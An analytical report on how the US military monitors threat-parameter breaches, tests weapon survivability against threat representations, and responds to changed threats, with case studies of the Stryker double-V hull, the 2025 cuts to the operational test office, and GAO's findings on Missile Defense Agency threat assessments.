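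The ten-year rule should make early breaches rare. If the invented aircraft entered service today, the radar would reach about 106 kilometers ten years from now. Designers who followed the rule and had an accurate forecast would have required a missile with a longer range than that. A breach after 7.9 years would suggest that the forecast was wrong when they set the requirement, or that the program knew about the shortfall and accepted it.

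### The Configuration Steering Board

After a breach, the program manager must convene the Configuration Steering Board, a panel that reviews changes to a weapon's requirements and significant technical changes that could affect its cost or schedule. The board meets every year, and the manager and the program's analyst can also bring a breach to a special meeting. They explain what the breach means for the weapon and discuss how to respond.

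The board is a natural place for this decision, since it exists to examine changes such as a new jammer or missile. Its members have to weigh that change against the price and delay of responding, so a breach doesn't guarantee a response. Neither the department's instruction nor the Air Force's sets a deadline for the meeting, and neither requires halting production or grounding a weapon already in service after a breach. An intelligence center issues the notice, so the program manager can't easily suppress it, but the manager has a lot of influence over how quickly the board acts.

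The Department of Defense lists three kinds of response in its guidebook: revised requirements, incremental upgrades and new programs. For the hypothetical aircraft, a revised requirement might call for a missile with a range of 130 kilometers. An upgrade might add a jammer or a coating that reflects less of the radar's signal. If the enemy's radars were improving too quickly for any affordable change to keep up, the service might start work on a different aircraft.

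The service can also relax a requirement. It might decide that the aircraft should no longer attack targets defended by the new radar, and leave them to another weapon. The claim that the aircraft can survive its missions would be true again, but only because those missions no longer included the defended targets. This may be the right choice when the alternative costs billions of dollars, provided that commanders know about the new limit and the other weapon can hit those targets. Commanders can also change how they use the aircraft, for example by having other forces destroy the radar first. That takes much less time than a retrofit and may protect crews until one is ready.

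Most breaches will probably come after a weapon enters service, because it spends most of its life there. The commands that operate the weapon can then submit requirements for modifications, and the commands that maintain it help build the case for them. A well-documented breach should strengthen that case, because it ties the request to a performance level that officials agreed was essential before anyone knew how much restoring it would cost.

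### The joint review after January 2026

The board belongs to the service buying the weapon. *Acquisition Intelligence* adds a review by the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer. The Joint Staff is to review breaches "as required" with the program office, the requirement's sponsor and representatives of the joint boards that oversee each area of capability, and to recommend responses to the sponsor.

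The review was advisory, but reviewers from outside the service could notice things the service might miss or prefer to ignore. They could ask whether the radar also endangered Navy aircraft, or whether destroying it with an Army missile would cost less than modifying the Air Force's fleet. They also had less reason to protect the program's budget.

This review took its procedures from the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the requirements process that the department replaced in January 2026. The Department of Defense's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, the memorandum behind the change, ordered officials to remove references to the old process from the acquisition directives and associated instructions. But the Defense Acquisition University's log shows no revision of *Acquisition Intelligence*, which therefore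 still assigns breaches to the Joint Staff under the old rules, even though that process has ended for new programs.

It is unclear how the successor, the Joint Forces Requirement Process, handles breaches, but the thresholds themselves still exist. Before the Space Force certifies an acquisition strategy, its intelligence staff must confirm that "approved" parameters support the planned capability, as Joint Staff guidance directs. (The April 2026 amendment expands the abbreviation CIP as "capability intelligence parameter", which may be a new name or an error.) But this check happens before the program's strategy is final, possibly many years before an adversary passes a threshold, and the amendment's certification procedure has no step for a later breach.

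Programs that were already in the old process may keep the joint review for a while, because they continue under transition rules that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in August 2025. For new programs, the review may well have become weaker even if the Joint Staff still carries it out, because the services now approve their own requirements and have less reason to follow a recommendation to change one. The 2025 memorandum also told the services to review their own requirements processes, which could lead each to handle breaches differently.

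The reforms may still improve the response in some cases. Under the old arrangements, a program that needed a jammer had to find the money in its own budget or wait for the next budget. The Department of War's new portfolio acquisition executives could shorten that wait. If getting the money took two of the six years needed to retrofit the invented aircraft, an executive who could provide it at once would lengthen the decision window from 1.9 years to 3.9. But the executive could also spend the money on something else, with less outside pressure to explain why the breach could wait.

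### What thresholds miss

A threshold applies only to the threats somebody thought to include. The invented aircraft has a parameter for radar, but an enemy might detect it with an infrared sensor that picks up engine heat. The radar's power and antenna would stay the same, and the center that monitored them would correctly report no breach.

The department has some ways to look for threats that aren't on the list. It assigns a separate intelligence cell to track technology trends around the world and assess emerging threats. The Space Force also asks sponsors to name dangerous emerging technologies, which extends the list to weapons that nobody has fielded, but only those the sponsor thinks of. Thresholds can make unlisted threats easier to miss, because they define the highest priorities for intelligence reporting and so draw analysts away from everything else. Focusing a small staff on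 the list is probably still better than having it watch every threat equally but poorly, but the risk of missing other threats is a reason to keep a few analysts whose job does not depend on the list.

Adversaries can also defeat a weapon with several advances that are each too small to cause a breach. Suppose the enemy raises its radar's power by 50 percent and its antenna area by 30 percent. Power times area rises to 1.95 times the old figure, well short of the 2.44 threshold. If new signal processing also lets the radar work with echoes 23 percent weaker, the combined improvement is about 2.53 times, and the radar detects the aircraft at roughly 101 kilometers. A center that monitored only power and antenna area would miss the breach.

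Stating the parameter as a detection range of 100 kilometers would solve this problem, because it covers every improvement that affects the range. But analysts can't observe the range directly and have to calculate it from estimates of all the parts, including software they may know little about. It seems best to keep both versions, monitoring the measurable quantities daily and recalculating the range whenever any of them changes. Combinations of separate weapons are even harder to cover. A radar and a missile that are each harmless to the aircraft may be dangerous once the enemy connects them, but the two may appear in separate modules. The Air Force's instruction to consider the mix of enemy forces at least allows a parameter to cover such a case.

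The instruction sensibly calls for parameters to take account of enemy doctrine, tactics and the expected use of weapons. But tactics can change much faster than equipment, so new tactics leave the least time to respond. For example, a parameter based on the size of the Iraqi insurgents' explosives might not have been breached when they moved the charges from the roadside to underneath the vehicles.

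The invented aircraft has the same weakness. It fires from 100 kilometers because the radar beside the target has a range of only 80. If the enemy puts the same radar on a truck and drives it 20 kilometers toward the approaching aircraft, the radar will detect the aircraft at its firing point. The enemy would have to guess the direction of the attack or buy enough radars to cover several, but it would need no new technology. A forecast based on 12 percent growth would still show 7.9 years to the breach. Analysts who had asked what the enemy could do with its existing radars would have found that the aircraft was already vulnerable when its users set the parameter.

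## How survivability claims are tested and reopened

Engineers can calculate how far away a radar should detect the invented aircraft, but the result is only as good as their models of the aircraft and the radar. Testers therefore test the weapon against a stand-in that behaves like the enemy before a service commits to full production. They use the threat baseline to choose the stand-in, and a good result means little if the stand-in doesn't closely resemble the real threat.

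### From the baseline to the test plan

In the Air Force, a program's intelligence analysts and chief developmental tester work with the intelligence staff of the service's operational test center to specify the types of threat the weapon must face. They do this in the Test and Evaluation Master Plan, which covers the program's tests from development to the final trials. The commands that will use and maintain the weapon then develop a threat list and scenarios with the test center and the intelligence organizations. For the invented aircraft, the plan might specify long-range search radars as a type of threat. The list would name a particular radar, and the scenario would describe where the enemy puts it, how well its crew is trained and what other defenses are nearby.

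The Department of Defense's February 2025 instruction for the Air Force makes testers responsible for ensuring that the list and the test environment are realistic. Testers also identify any threats they need beyond those in the master plan. This helps because years can pass between the plan and the trials, and an intelligence production center may revise a threat module in the meantime. A revised module reaches every VOLT report at once, but it doesn't change the equipment on a test range. If analysts learn that a radar has a new mode that resists jamming, testers need a simulator with that mode before they can find out whether the aircraft's jammer still works.

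No program can test its weapon against every attack in the baseline, so testers pick a sample, and engineers use models to estimate how the weapon would perform against the rest.

### Threat representations

A threat representation is a model, simulator, target or captured weapon that stands in for the real threat in a test. A real weapon is usually the most convincing representation, so the United States tries to obtain foreign weapons. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes a group that collects testers' requests for these weapons, ranks them and passes them to the organizations that acquire the weapons. In fiscal 2025 the group listed the 50 highest priorities for the following year.

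When engineers can't get the real weapon, they build a substitute from intelligence about it. The substitute may be physical, such as a target drone or a radar simulator, or it may exist only in software. For some threats, software is the main option. The group is developing a model of one high-priority threat to satellites because security, safety and policy prevent the United States from fully testing against it in live tests.

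A good simulator also has to react to jamming as a real enemy radar might, by changing frequency or switching to another mode. Engineers call such a simulator "closed-loop". A recording of the radar would keep playing the same signal, so testers might credit a jammer with defeating a radar that would have recovered within seconds.

Before testers rely on a representation, specialists check it in stages. Verification establishes that it works as its designers intended. Validation compares it with intelligence about the real threat and estimates how far the two may differ. (Validation of a VOLT report is a different check, which concerns the document's quality.) Accreditation is the decision that the representation is good enough for a particular use.

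The last stage depends on the use because an error that is harmless in one test can decide the result of another. Suppose the real radar's power times antenna area is within 20 percent of the simulator's. Detection range grows with the fourth root of that product, so the real range should be within about 5 percent of the simulated one. If the simulator detects the aircraft at 80 kilometers, the real radar would detect it somewhere between 76 and 84, and the aircraft can still fire safely from 100. Some years later, analysts conclude that the enemy has a stronger radar, and engineers upgrade the simulator to match. It now detects the aircraft at 97 kilometers. With the same uncertainty, the real range could be anywhere from 92 to 102 kilometers, so the simulator can no longer show whether the aircraft would survive, even though it is as accurate as before.

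### The threat resource group in fiscal 2025

The Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity oversees these checks for DOT&E. DOT&E and DIA have run it jointly since 2000, and it employs DIA analysts, engineers, modelers and scientists. In fiscal 2025 it provided intelligence, expertise and oversight for 14 efforts to validate threat representations, including work for the F-35 fighter, the B-21 bomber, a new airborne jammer and a Navy system that generates electronic warfare conditions for tests. DOT&E also credits it with finishing 20 models of radio-frequency, infrared and optical threats, and more than 50 detailed closed-loop models.

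The group's database covers about 3,380 threats, including missiles, torpedoes and tanks. It also has details of more than 2,000 threat representations, targets, models and foreign weapons that testers might use. These totals don't show how many threats lack a representation, because one programmable simulator can imitate several radars, and a common missile may have several models. If each entry covered just one threat, with no overlap, about 1,400 threats would have no representation.

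Testers can also help correct the baseline. During the year, the group reviewed the classified VOLT report for a program on DOT&E's oversight list to update it for current cyber threats. The review covered vulnerabilities that come with newer technologies, including machine learning, 5G networks and cloud computing. The revised report gave test planners a basis for deciding which cyberattacks the system should have to withstand. The group did a similar review for missile defense and passed DOT&E's concerns to the report's author.

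This is a sensible use of people who know both the intelligence and the tests. A report written before a system moved its data to the cloud could be accurate about every attacker it describes and still omit the attacks that now matter most. But DOT&E doesn't name the program or disclose what the reviewers changed, so outsiders can't judge whether the old report was slightly out of date or seriously wrong. DOT&E also lists the group's activities without reporting how often a representation failed validation or how many tests went ahead without a suitable one.

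### The tests and the independent report

Operational testers assess whether an ordinary unit can do its job with the weapon (effectiveness) and whether the weapon is reliable and easy enough to maintain (suitability). The troops who play the enemy should attack whatever the weapon depends on. For a self-driving Army truck, for instance, the threat resource group helped find a way to imitate an enemy who uses lasers to degrade the sensors the truck steers by.

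In a live-fire test, engineers attack the weapon, or parts of it, with munitions it is likely to face in combat. They measure the damage and estimate what would have happened to the crew. Testing complete vehicles this way is expensive and destructive, so programs also test components and use computer models.

Under Title 10 of the US Code, a major weapon cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has had both kinds of test. DOT&E approves the test plans of programs on its oversight list, assesses the results and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Its independence from the services matters most here, because a service that has spent ten years and several billion dollars on a weapon wants a favorable report. But the report doesn't expire, and the weapon may stay in use for another 30 years.

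### Four responses to a changed threat

When the threat to a fielded weapon grows, the people responsible for it can update its data, change tactics, modify the weapon or accept the risk. The table shows who usually decides and how long each response takes. The times for updating data and changing tactics are rough because they depend heavily on the weapon and on what analysts already know.

| Response | Who usually decides | Time needed | Effect on the survivability claim |
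|---|---|---|---|
| New mission data | The program office and the units that program the weapon, using data from intelligence production centers | Days or weeks if the data exist, and possibly years if they don't | The weapon can recognize and counter more attacks |
| Changed tactics | Operational commanders | Hours to months | The enemy has fewer chances to attack, or the weapon does fewer missions |
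| Physical modification | The service, usually at the request of the command that uses the weapon, and subject to funding | Over a year even for an urgent program, and often much longer | The weapon can withstand more attacks |
| Accepted risk | Commanders for a single mission, and the service through its budget | None | The claim is weaker or false, and people use the weapon anyway |

The four often occur together. A commander whose trucks face bigger mines can send engineers ahead to clear the road the next morning. That slows every convoy, so the commander may also ask for better armor. Until the armor arrives, the crews face whatever risk the new tactics haven't removed.

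Accepting the risk can be reasonable, since a service with a limited budget may save more lives by spending the money on another weapon. But a service also accepts the risk by default when it hasn't considered the new threat, and outsiders can't easily distinguish this from a deliberate decision.

### Mission data and the priorities nobody had to set

New intelligence mission data can be the quickest technical fix, since it may not require changing the hardware. This is the technical information a fielded weapon needs to recognize and counter threats. It includes signatures (such as a particular radar's radio frequencies or a particular submarine's sound), details for jamming enemy electronics, the performance of foreign weapons, the size and structure of enemy forces, and maps.

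In effect, the weapon carries a copy of part of the threat baseline. If an enemy changes a radar's signal, the aircraft's warning system may fail to match it to anything in its files, or may mistake it for something harmless. The aircraft's defenses then stop working properly even though every component works. Analysts can correct the threat library in an afternoon, but the correction doesn't help the pilot until someone has turned it into a file, tested it and loaded it onto the aircraft.

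Programs that depend on such data must write a Lifecycle Mission Data Plan, which sets out the data the weapon will need from the start of the program until its disposal. GAO found in 2016 that these plans sorted the data from easiest to hardest to obtain, and so did not show which data the weapon most needed for its mission. As of July 2016, no rule required anyone to set such priorities for a program, a service or the whole department.

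The order matters because the intelligence centers cannot produce every signature at once. An aircraft might need 200 signatures from a center that can produce 40 a year. If the center starts with the easiest, the signature of the enemy's newest missile radar might arrive in the fifth year, after those of dozens of radars that could never have harmed the aircraft.

The department had tried to deal with the problem earlier. A January 2013 directive established a senior steering group for mission data, but a DIA official told GAO that it never met. The F-35, which relies on mission data more than earlier fighters did, finally got officials' attention. The program first released its requirements in 2008, and the department later called the amount and variety of data a unique challenge. Officials gave the shortfall as their main reason for creating a new executive group and task force, which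 a joint memorandum formally established in December 2015. So for at least one weapon, a problem with the supposedly quick response lasted more than seven years.

The task force proposed four levels of priority, based on what would happen if the data never arrived:

1. The mission would suffer unacceptably, and the crew would have no way around the problem.
2. The mission would suffer significantly, but the crew could use an acceptable workaround and would have to.
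3. The loss would be small enough for the crew to tolerate, and a workaround would be optional.
4. The mission would suffer little or not at all.

The Air Force tried the scheme on 150 of its data needs in May 2016. GAO still recommended a firm requirement, partly because earlier efforts had failed and partly because the April 2016 draft of a revised directive did not include such a requirement. The department agreed. By February 2025, an Air Force instruction had put the Air Force and Space Force intelligence staffs in charge of ranking these needs under a framework the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2020. The instruction left the procedure to separate guidance. Assigning responsibility for the priorities was real progress, but it took years.

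### A new hull for the Stryker

The Stryker is one of the best publicly documented cases of a fielded weapon being physically modified because its survivability claim failed. The flat-bottomed version first went to Afghanistan in June 2009 with the 5th Stryker Brigade, 2nd Infantry Division. The brigade had 37 soldiers killed and 238 wounded during its year in Kandahar, according to Stars and Stripes' *Army soon to field double-V hull Strykers to protect against blasts* (2011). Some of these casualties may have happened outside the vehicles, but the newspaper attributes the redesign to the deaths of dozens of soldiers riding in flat-bottomed Strykers.

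DOT&E traces the new hull to an Operational Needs Statement, an urgent request from commanders in the field. As far as the public record shows, the Army learned from its own losses that its assumption about the enemy was wrong. It contains no mention of a warning from an intelligence center or the breach of a threshold.

The Pentagon's acquisition chief then authorized development on April 6, 2010, and DOT&E approved the Army's test plan on June 28. Production began in July, according to Stars and Stripes' *Fleet of double-V hull Strykers growing in Afghanistan* (2011). According to the Department of Defense's 2011 acquisition report on the Stryker, the program's Configuration Steering Board saw initial live-fire and reliability results on March 2, 2011, and officials then authorized an initial purchase. The Army had started building vehicles about eight months before the board saw how the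 hull performed. This would have wasted money and time if the hull had failed, but waiting for the results would have kept soldiers longer in vehicles the Army already knew were inadequate.

The testers compared the two hulls directly. According to a 2012 briefing published by NDIA, an association of defense companies, they first carried out 12 blast events against flat-bottomed Strykers with the extra protection used in Afghanistan, then ran a comparable series against the new hull. Such a comparison is useful when nobody knows exactly how large the enemy's next bomb will be, because it can show that one hull is better against several charges even if it can't show that either is good enough against all of them. By the time of the briefing, the program had completed 41 live-fire events and had six left. The new hull gave better protection, though the details are classified.

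For the operational test, a unit drove the new vehicles over Afghan-like terrain at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and completed all its missions. The vehicles handled and braked better on flat ground than the old ones. They were slightly less able to cross slopes and soft soil, but the testers saw no effect on the missions. In its first assessment of the infantry carrier, DOT&E also found the new version more reliable and easier to maintain. It later judged every version of the new vehicle effective "for deployment into Afghanistan", which limits the claim to one theater.

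The U.S. Army's *Army producing enhanced Stryker with double-V hull* announced an initial 150 vehicles for soldiers in Afghanistan, and they began to arrive in early summer 2011. That was about 14 months after the acquisition chief's decision, which is fast for an armored vehicle. But the 5th Brigade, which revealed the problem, had reached Kandahar two years earlier and finished its tour a year earlier.

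In their first six months in Afghanistan, the new Strykers took a dozen bomb hits before anyone inside one died, in November 2011. This was encouraging but weak evidence. If each hit had a 10 percent chance of killing someone, 12 hits would still pass without a death about 28 percent of the time (0.9¹²). *Army to field more 'double-V hull' Strykers* (Lopez, 2012) reports that the number of incidents had risen to about 40 by March 2012. Later that year, in an Army article reposted by DefenceTalk, the officer who managed the Stryker fleet called the new hull a success. He had an interest in saying so, but the live-fire tests support him.

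Defense Industry Daily's *US Army moves ahead with Stryker hull modification* reports that the Army's order grew from 450 vehicles to 742. StrategyPage's *Armor* (2011), a less authoritative source, puts the price of the latest ones at about $2.1 million each. At that price, 742 vehicles would cost roughly $1.6 billion. The new hull added less than this to the cost, because the total covers whole vehicles and the Army converted some from older ones.

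For that money, the Army could equip two of its eight Stryker brigades. By 2014 it had nine brigades and wanted the new hull for all of them, according to StrategyPage's *Armor* (2014), but could not afford it. More than half of the Stryker's variants still had flat bottoms in fiscal 2020. The Army had modified part of the fleet and accepted the risk for the rest. That decision was easier to defend once its brigades were no longer driving through Kandahar, but survivability now varied from one Stryker to another.

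The heavier protection also seems to have reduced the vehicle's mobility. The Army later developed an upgrade, the DVH A1, and ran live-fire tests on it from March 2016 to March 2017 and an operational test in September 2018. In a May 2019 report, DOT&E found that the upgrade would "restore tactical mobility" compared with the first double-V vehicle. Testers had seen no significant loss of mobility when they judged that vehicle for Afghanistan, so either the loss mattered more elsewhere or the early tests understated it. In both cases, a modification that protected crews from one threat left a weakness that took the Army most of a decade to correct.

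### What forces a service to reopen the claim

Neither the department's nor the Air Force's instructions on acquisition intelligence require a service to retest a fielded weapon, or to formally reassess its survivability claim, just because the threat baseline has changed. Whether a service does so depends mostly on upgrades and funding.

The Air Force instruction gives the commands that maintain weapons two duties that could lead to a reassessment. They must work with the intelligence agencies to identify threats to the long-term survivability of weapons in service, and they must make sure that programs receive the threat intelligence they need for upgrades and new mission data. Like a breach of a critical intelligence parameter, these duties can lead to a request for money or a discussion of the problem, but they don't require a new test or suspend the existing survivability claim.

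Title 10 requires live-fire tests for new weapons and for upgrades likely to affect a major weapon's survivability significantly. The law therefore requires testing when a change to the weapon affects the first premise of the survivability argument, about what the system can withstand, but has no equivalent requirement when the second premise, about the enemy, becomes false.

This gives a service an odd incentive to keep an old hull when a new threat appears, because the last favorable report on it still stands, while a better hull would have to be proven under DOT&E's supervision. The Army did set off bombs under flat-bottomed Strykers again during the double-V program, but as a baseline for the new hull. If it had decided that a new hull was too expensive, it might never have conducted those 12 test events.

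Most changes in the baseline don't affect a given weapon, and live-fire tests are too costly to repeat after every change. But a service could reassess a claim without a new test by having an analyst check the old test report against the new baseline and record whether the threats in the test are still severe enough. For many weapons this would take days, and it would at least distinguish a risk the service had accepted from one it hadn't noticed.

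### The cuts at the test office

Without a firm rule, much depends on whether someone outside the services has the time and knowledge to ask difficult questions. DOT&E has filled that role, but the office is now much smaller.

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganization of the Pentagon's operational testing office. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. A defense official put the previous staff at 94, including 82 civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon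 testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO later counted 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled.

Unnamed sources suggested another motive in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025). They said the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the administration's proposed missile shield, had helped to trigger the order. The timing makes this plausible, but anonymous accounts are weak evidence of the Secretary's motives.

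Saving money and cutting duplication are legitimate aims, and the services have their own testers. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), based on a six-month audit, concludes that the changes reduced the office's capacity for oversight, though it acknowledges that they streamlined some processes. The action officers who follow individual programs told the auditors that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. One gap in expertise was in electronic warfare, where threats can change with a software update. The end of a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that manages the office's test data, disrupted the officers' access to that data for about two months. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work.

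The office also shrank its oversight list from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Staff told GAO that some of the removed programs had ended or merged with others, and that the office had decided it no longer needed to oversee the rest. Even so, the number of programs per authorized civilian position rose from about two to nearly six. That ratio has since improved somewhat, because the office had 45 positions by January 2026, according to GAO. The recovery was uneven. Space and strategic warfare fell from 14 positions to three and then rose to nine, while land and expeditionary warfare, which would cover a vehicle like the Stryker, fell from 19 to four and then rose only to five.

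The office's oversight is particularly limited for programs in the middle tier of acquisition, a route that lets the services prototype and field weapons without many of the usual steps. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programs, but by February 2026 its list included only 15 of roughly 110, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Action officers worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

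In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They argued that the department had still not produced any analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026. They also cited a law Congress passed after the reorganization, which requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its statutory job. They added that the loss of senior civilian deputies had weakened the office in its dealings with the generals and admirals who run weapon programs.

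The evidence of harm so far is mostly what overworked staff have told auditors. They know the work best, but they also have reason to want their colleagues back. Nobody has publicly identified a weapon that reached troops with a flaw the old office would have caught, but this is unsurprising because the worry is about undocumented shortfalls, which may come to light only in combat. The threat resource group was busy in fiscal 2025, giving action officers more than 75 briefings on cyber threats. That doesn't settle whether the order did harm, because the order came with only four months of the year left and briefings are less useful if officers have no time to apply them.

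Outsiders may also find it harder to follow what happens next. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group. The department said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. *Пентагон закрыл доступ к отчетам об испытаниях оружия* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, describes the concern more specifically as a fear that adversaries would use AI to exploit the reports. The concern is plausible, because a list of American weapons' weaknesses is useful to an enemy and AI makes it easier to piece together details from thousands of pages. But the reports were unclassified, and federal law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version. Members of Congress have demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid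 oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Much of the public record on the Stryker's hull comes from those reports. The reports were still on the department's website in mid-August for anyone who had the addresses, and POGO has published links to them.

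## Missile defense decisions made on old threat assessments

The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) develops most of the radars, interceptors and command systems that the United States uses to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its engineers need to know how fast foreign missiles fly, how they look to a sensor, and what decoys they release to hide the warhead. In 2019 GAO reported that MDA had recently made design decisions using threat assessments that were several years old, because the newer ones it had requested had not arrived.

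MDA also has unusual freedom in how it uses intelligence. When the Pentagon set up the agency in 2002, it exempted MDA from the standard process for setting requirements, so that engineers could field limited defenses quickly and improve them later. The exemption also let MDA skip several of the reviews that intelligence organizations conduct of other weapon programs.

### How GAO studied the agency

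The auditors worked from February 2018 to May 2019. They read policies, engineering documents and meeting summaries, and sent questions to MDA and the intelligence organizations. They also interviewed officials at MDA and those organizations, along with testers, military staff and two of MDA's major contractors. They then compared the threats MDA was designing against with those intelligence analysts projected.

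The results of that comparison are secret. GAO's original report, issued in May 2019, is classified, and the public version from that December omits specific threats and how well the defenses cover them. Much of the public evidence about causes comes from officials who partly blamed each other's organizations. The dates are more reliable because they come from the intelligence organizations' own data.

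### Designing while the updates were late

The number of ballistic missile flight tests rose from about 70 in 2005 to nearly 180 in 2016. MDA needed current threat assessments of six countries, which GAO does not name, but analysts had published the latest ones between 2014 and 2016. MDA asked for updates in 2016 and 2017 and expected to receive them in 2019. Meanwhile, it used the old assessments to make design decisions for some parts of the missile defense system.

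MDA therefore faced a wait of roughly two to three years. An assessment from 2014 would have been about five years old when its replacement arrived, while policy allowed two years for the new modules.

GAO showed that the assessments were late and that design work went ahead without them. It concluded that the weapons "could have capability gaps or performance shortfalls", but it did not measure any loss of performance. The old assessments may have been right about the features that mattered, or the designs may have had enough margin to handle the changes. The classified comparison might show which threats the designs failed to cover, but it would not prove that late intelligence was the cause, since MDA might have left a threat out because countering it was too expensive or difficult.

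Combat since then hasn't settled the question. In April 2024 two US destroyers successfully engaged Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel, according to the fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*. But GAO did not publicly name the systems that MDA had designed with old assessments, and success against the missiles Iran fired is weak evidence of how the defenses would perform against another country's newest decoys.

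### Why the assessments were late

Demand for threat assessments had grown faster than the staff who write them. When a new foreign missile appears, MDA asks for a reference document on its size, performance and signature. Analysts take months to write one, and sometimes a year or more. Intelligence officials told GAO that they had been short of staff in 2016 and still were. The number of flight tests is only a rough guide to the analysts' workload, since a country can test the same missile many times. But several countries had also shown or tested new missiles that could reach the United States.

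During this period, DIA was switching to modules and VOLT reports. It had decided that it did not have the resources to run the old and new production processes side by side, so it was replacing the documents it had tailored for MDA. That left MDA with aging documents while the production centers were still writing the modules.

It was also unclear at first who should write MDA's VOLT report, because MDA, unlike the services, has no intelligence production center. MDA raised the matter with DIA in September 2017, and DIA replied in November that MDA could compile the report itself. The steering group that chose the modules first met in April 2018. The reform was meant to speed up threat assessments, but at least for a while it slowed them down for MDA, one of the customers that most needed them.

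MDA also ranked its requests in two lists. It ranked countries through the steering group, and individual missiles (119 in 2018) through a yearly process that the Joint Staff manages. Many of the same experts worked on both kinds of assessment, and they couldn't tell whether a missile near the top of one list mattered more than a country near the top of the other. They answered requests in the order they received them.

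Suppose a team has six requests that each take two months, and the one needed for an upcoming design decision came in last. MDA would receive the result after 12 months. If MDA had told the team to do that request first, the team would have done the same amount of work, but the result would have arrived after two months and each of the others two months later than before.

MDA defended its two lists as easier for the intelligence organizations to manage, because requests about missiles often went to production centers and requests about countries to DIA's regional offices. Its staff also discussed most new requests with analysts and could tell them when priorities changed. In January 2019, for example, MDA and the National Air and Space Intelligence Center agreed to lower the priority of a model of one new threat. Such conversations can resolve a conflict only if somebody notices it. Since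 a central group in MDA already handled every request, keeping a single list would probably have taken little extra work.

While MDA waited, it sent ad hoc requests to fill the gaps. Each request made sense to the engineers who needed an answer, but the same overstretched analysts had to handle them, which made the delays worse.

### How often to update, and how much to ask for

MDA wanted yearly modules so that it could respond quickly to advances in foreign missiles. On the standard two-year schedule, a module is a year old on average. A yearly refresh would reduce that to six months but double the number of updates. Nobody was meeting the two-year schedule, so MDA had more to gain from clearing the backlog of two or three years than from reducing the average age by six months.

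Money was part of the dispute. Weapon programs that need more than the standard intelligence support generally have to account for the extra resources, and the Air Force was already funding additional work at one production center for a major program. MDA had asked for faster updates without providing extra resources. It told GAO that the department had approved future funding for shortfalls in intelligence mission data, but this would not cover all the other assessments MDA needed. GAO did not decide which update interval was right, but recommended that the two sides work out whether MDA's needs required more resources.

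Intelligence officials and MDA also disagreed about the level of detail. The officials said a few general facts about a missile might be enough for some purposes, while other purposes required a study of it "from tip to tail". They wanted MDA to specify what it needed. MDA preferred to get as much as possible, because its engineers often did not yet know which details would be essential.

Both positions were reasonable. An engineer may not know which feature distinguishes a warhead from a decoy until the data arrive, but an exhaustive study of one missile delays work on the next. MDA could have first asked for the figures it needed for its next design decision and requested the rest later. The analysts could not easily suggest which figures those were, because they had little information about MDA's designs. They said that if they knew which threat characteristics MDA used most, they could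 focus their collection and analysis on those.

### Threat models that the developer built for itself

MDA turns threat assessments into threat models, which are computer simulations of foreign missiles. It combines the capabilities of selected models into a range of threats, called the "parametric threat space", and assigns part of that range to each radar or interceptor program. Engineers use the models to check their designs, and testers use them in simulated attacks. The software that distinguishes the warhead from decoys and debris is also based on the models.

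Department policy generally requires DIA to validate threat models that support acquisition decisions. GAO found that DIA had validated none of the "numerous" models MDA had developed since 2004.

MDA had practical reasons for building its own models. The intelligence organizations' models generally did not work with MDA's simulations, which also required more detail than analysts usually needed. According to MDA, representatives of the committee that coordinates missile analysis had said they lacked the staff to produce so many detailed models. MDA officials also said that only MDA could build the models in time for its schedule.

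These reasons explain why MDA built the models but not why nobody outside the agency validated them. Intelligence officials said they could validate another organization's model if they knew in detail what had gone into it. MDA thought this was impractical because it believed the analysts would have to sit with its modelers while they worked. Yet in 2010 JASON, an expert panel, had found that MDA's engineers and intelligence analysts needed to work together about that closely to plan for emerging threats.

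One mistake can affect both the design and the test. Suppose a modeler assumes that an enemy's decoys wobble more than its warhead. Engineers write software that ignores wobbling objects, and testers try it against the same model. The simulated interceptor finds the warhead every time. If the enemy's real decoys are steady, the real interceptor may chase one of them, and no number of simulations with that model would reveal the problem. Intelligence officials with a similar worry told GAO that MDA's engineering judgments could make the defenses perform well or badly for reasons unrelated to the actual threat.

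The developer also has a motive to make mistakes that favor its own design. In a 2008 publication cited by GAO, the Aerospace Corporation, a research center that supported MDA's threat modeling, acknowledged that modelers can come under pressure to tailor the modeled enemy missiles to what the current design can handle. A program office has much the same conflict of interest when it describes the threat its own system will face. GAO's public report gives no example of a model that MDA distorted in this way.

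MDA had a good argument for some independence, because a developer needs to explore threats beyond those that analysts have seen from a particular adversary. The intelligence officials accepted this need, but they rejected some MDA officials' view that they lacked expertise in the limits of what foreign missiles could do.

The evidence on how closely the models followed the intelligence is mixed. In September 2018, MDA told intelligence officials that it could trace every target, model and test to intelligence data. But the month before, the Army had reported in a memorandum that the independent test agency for missile defense could certify only some of the threat models in a recent ground test. The agency had traced the models in other ground tests. The department later objected that MDA validated its models internally, but GAO did not consider this a substitute for DIA's check. MDA's own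 director had signed a memorandum in April 2018 describing a culture that tolerated poorly vetted models and accepted the risk too readily.

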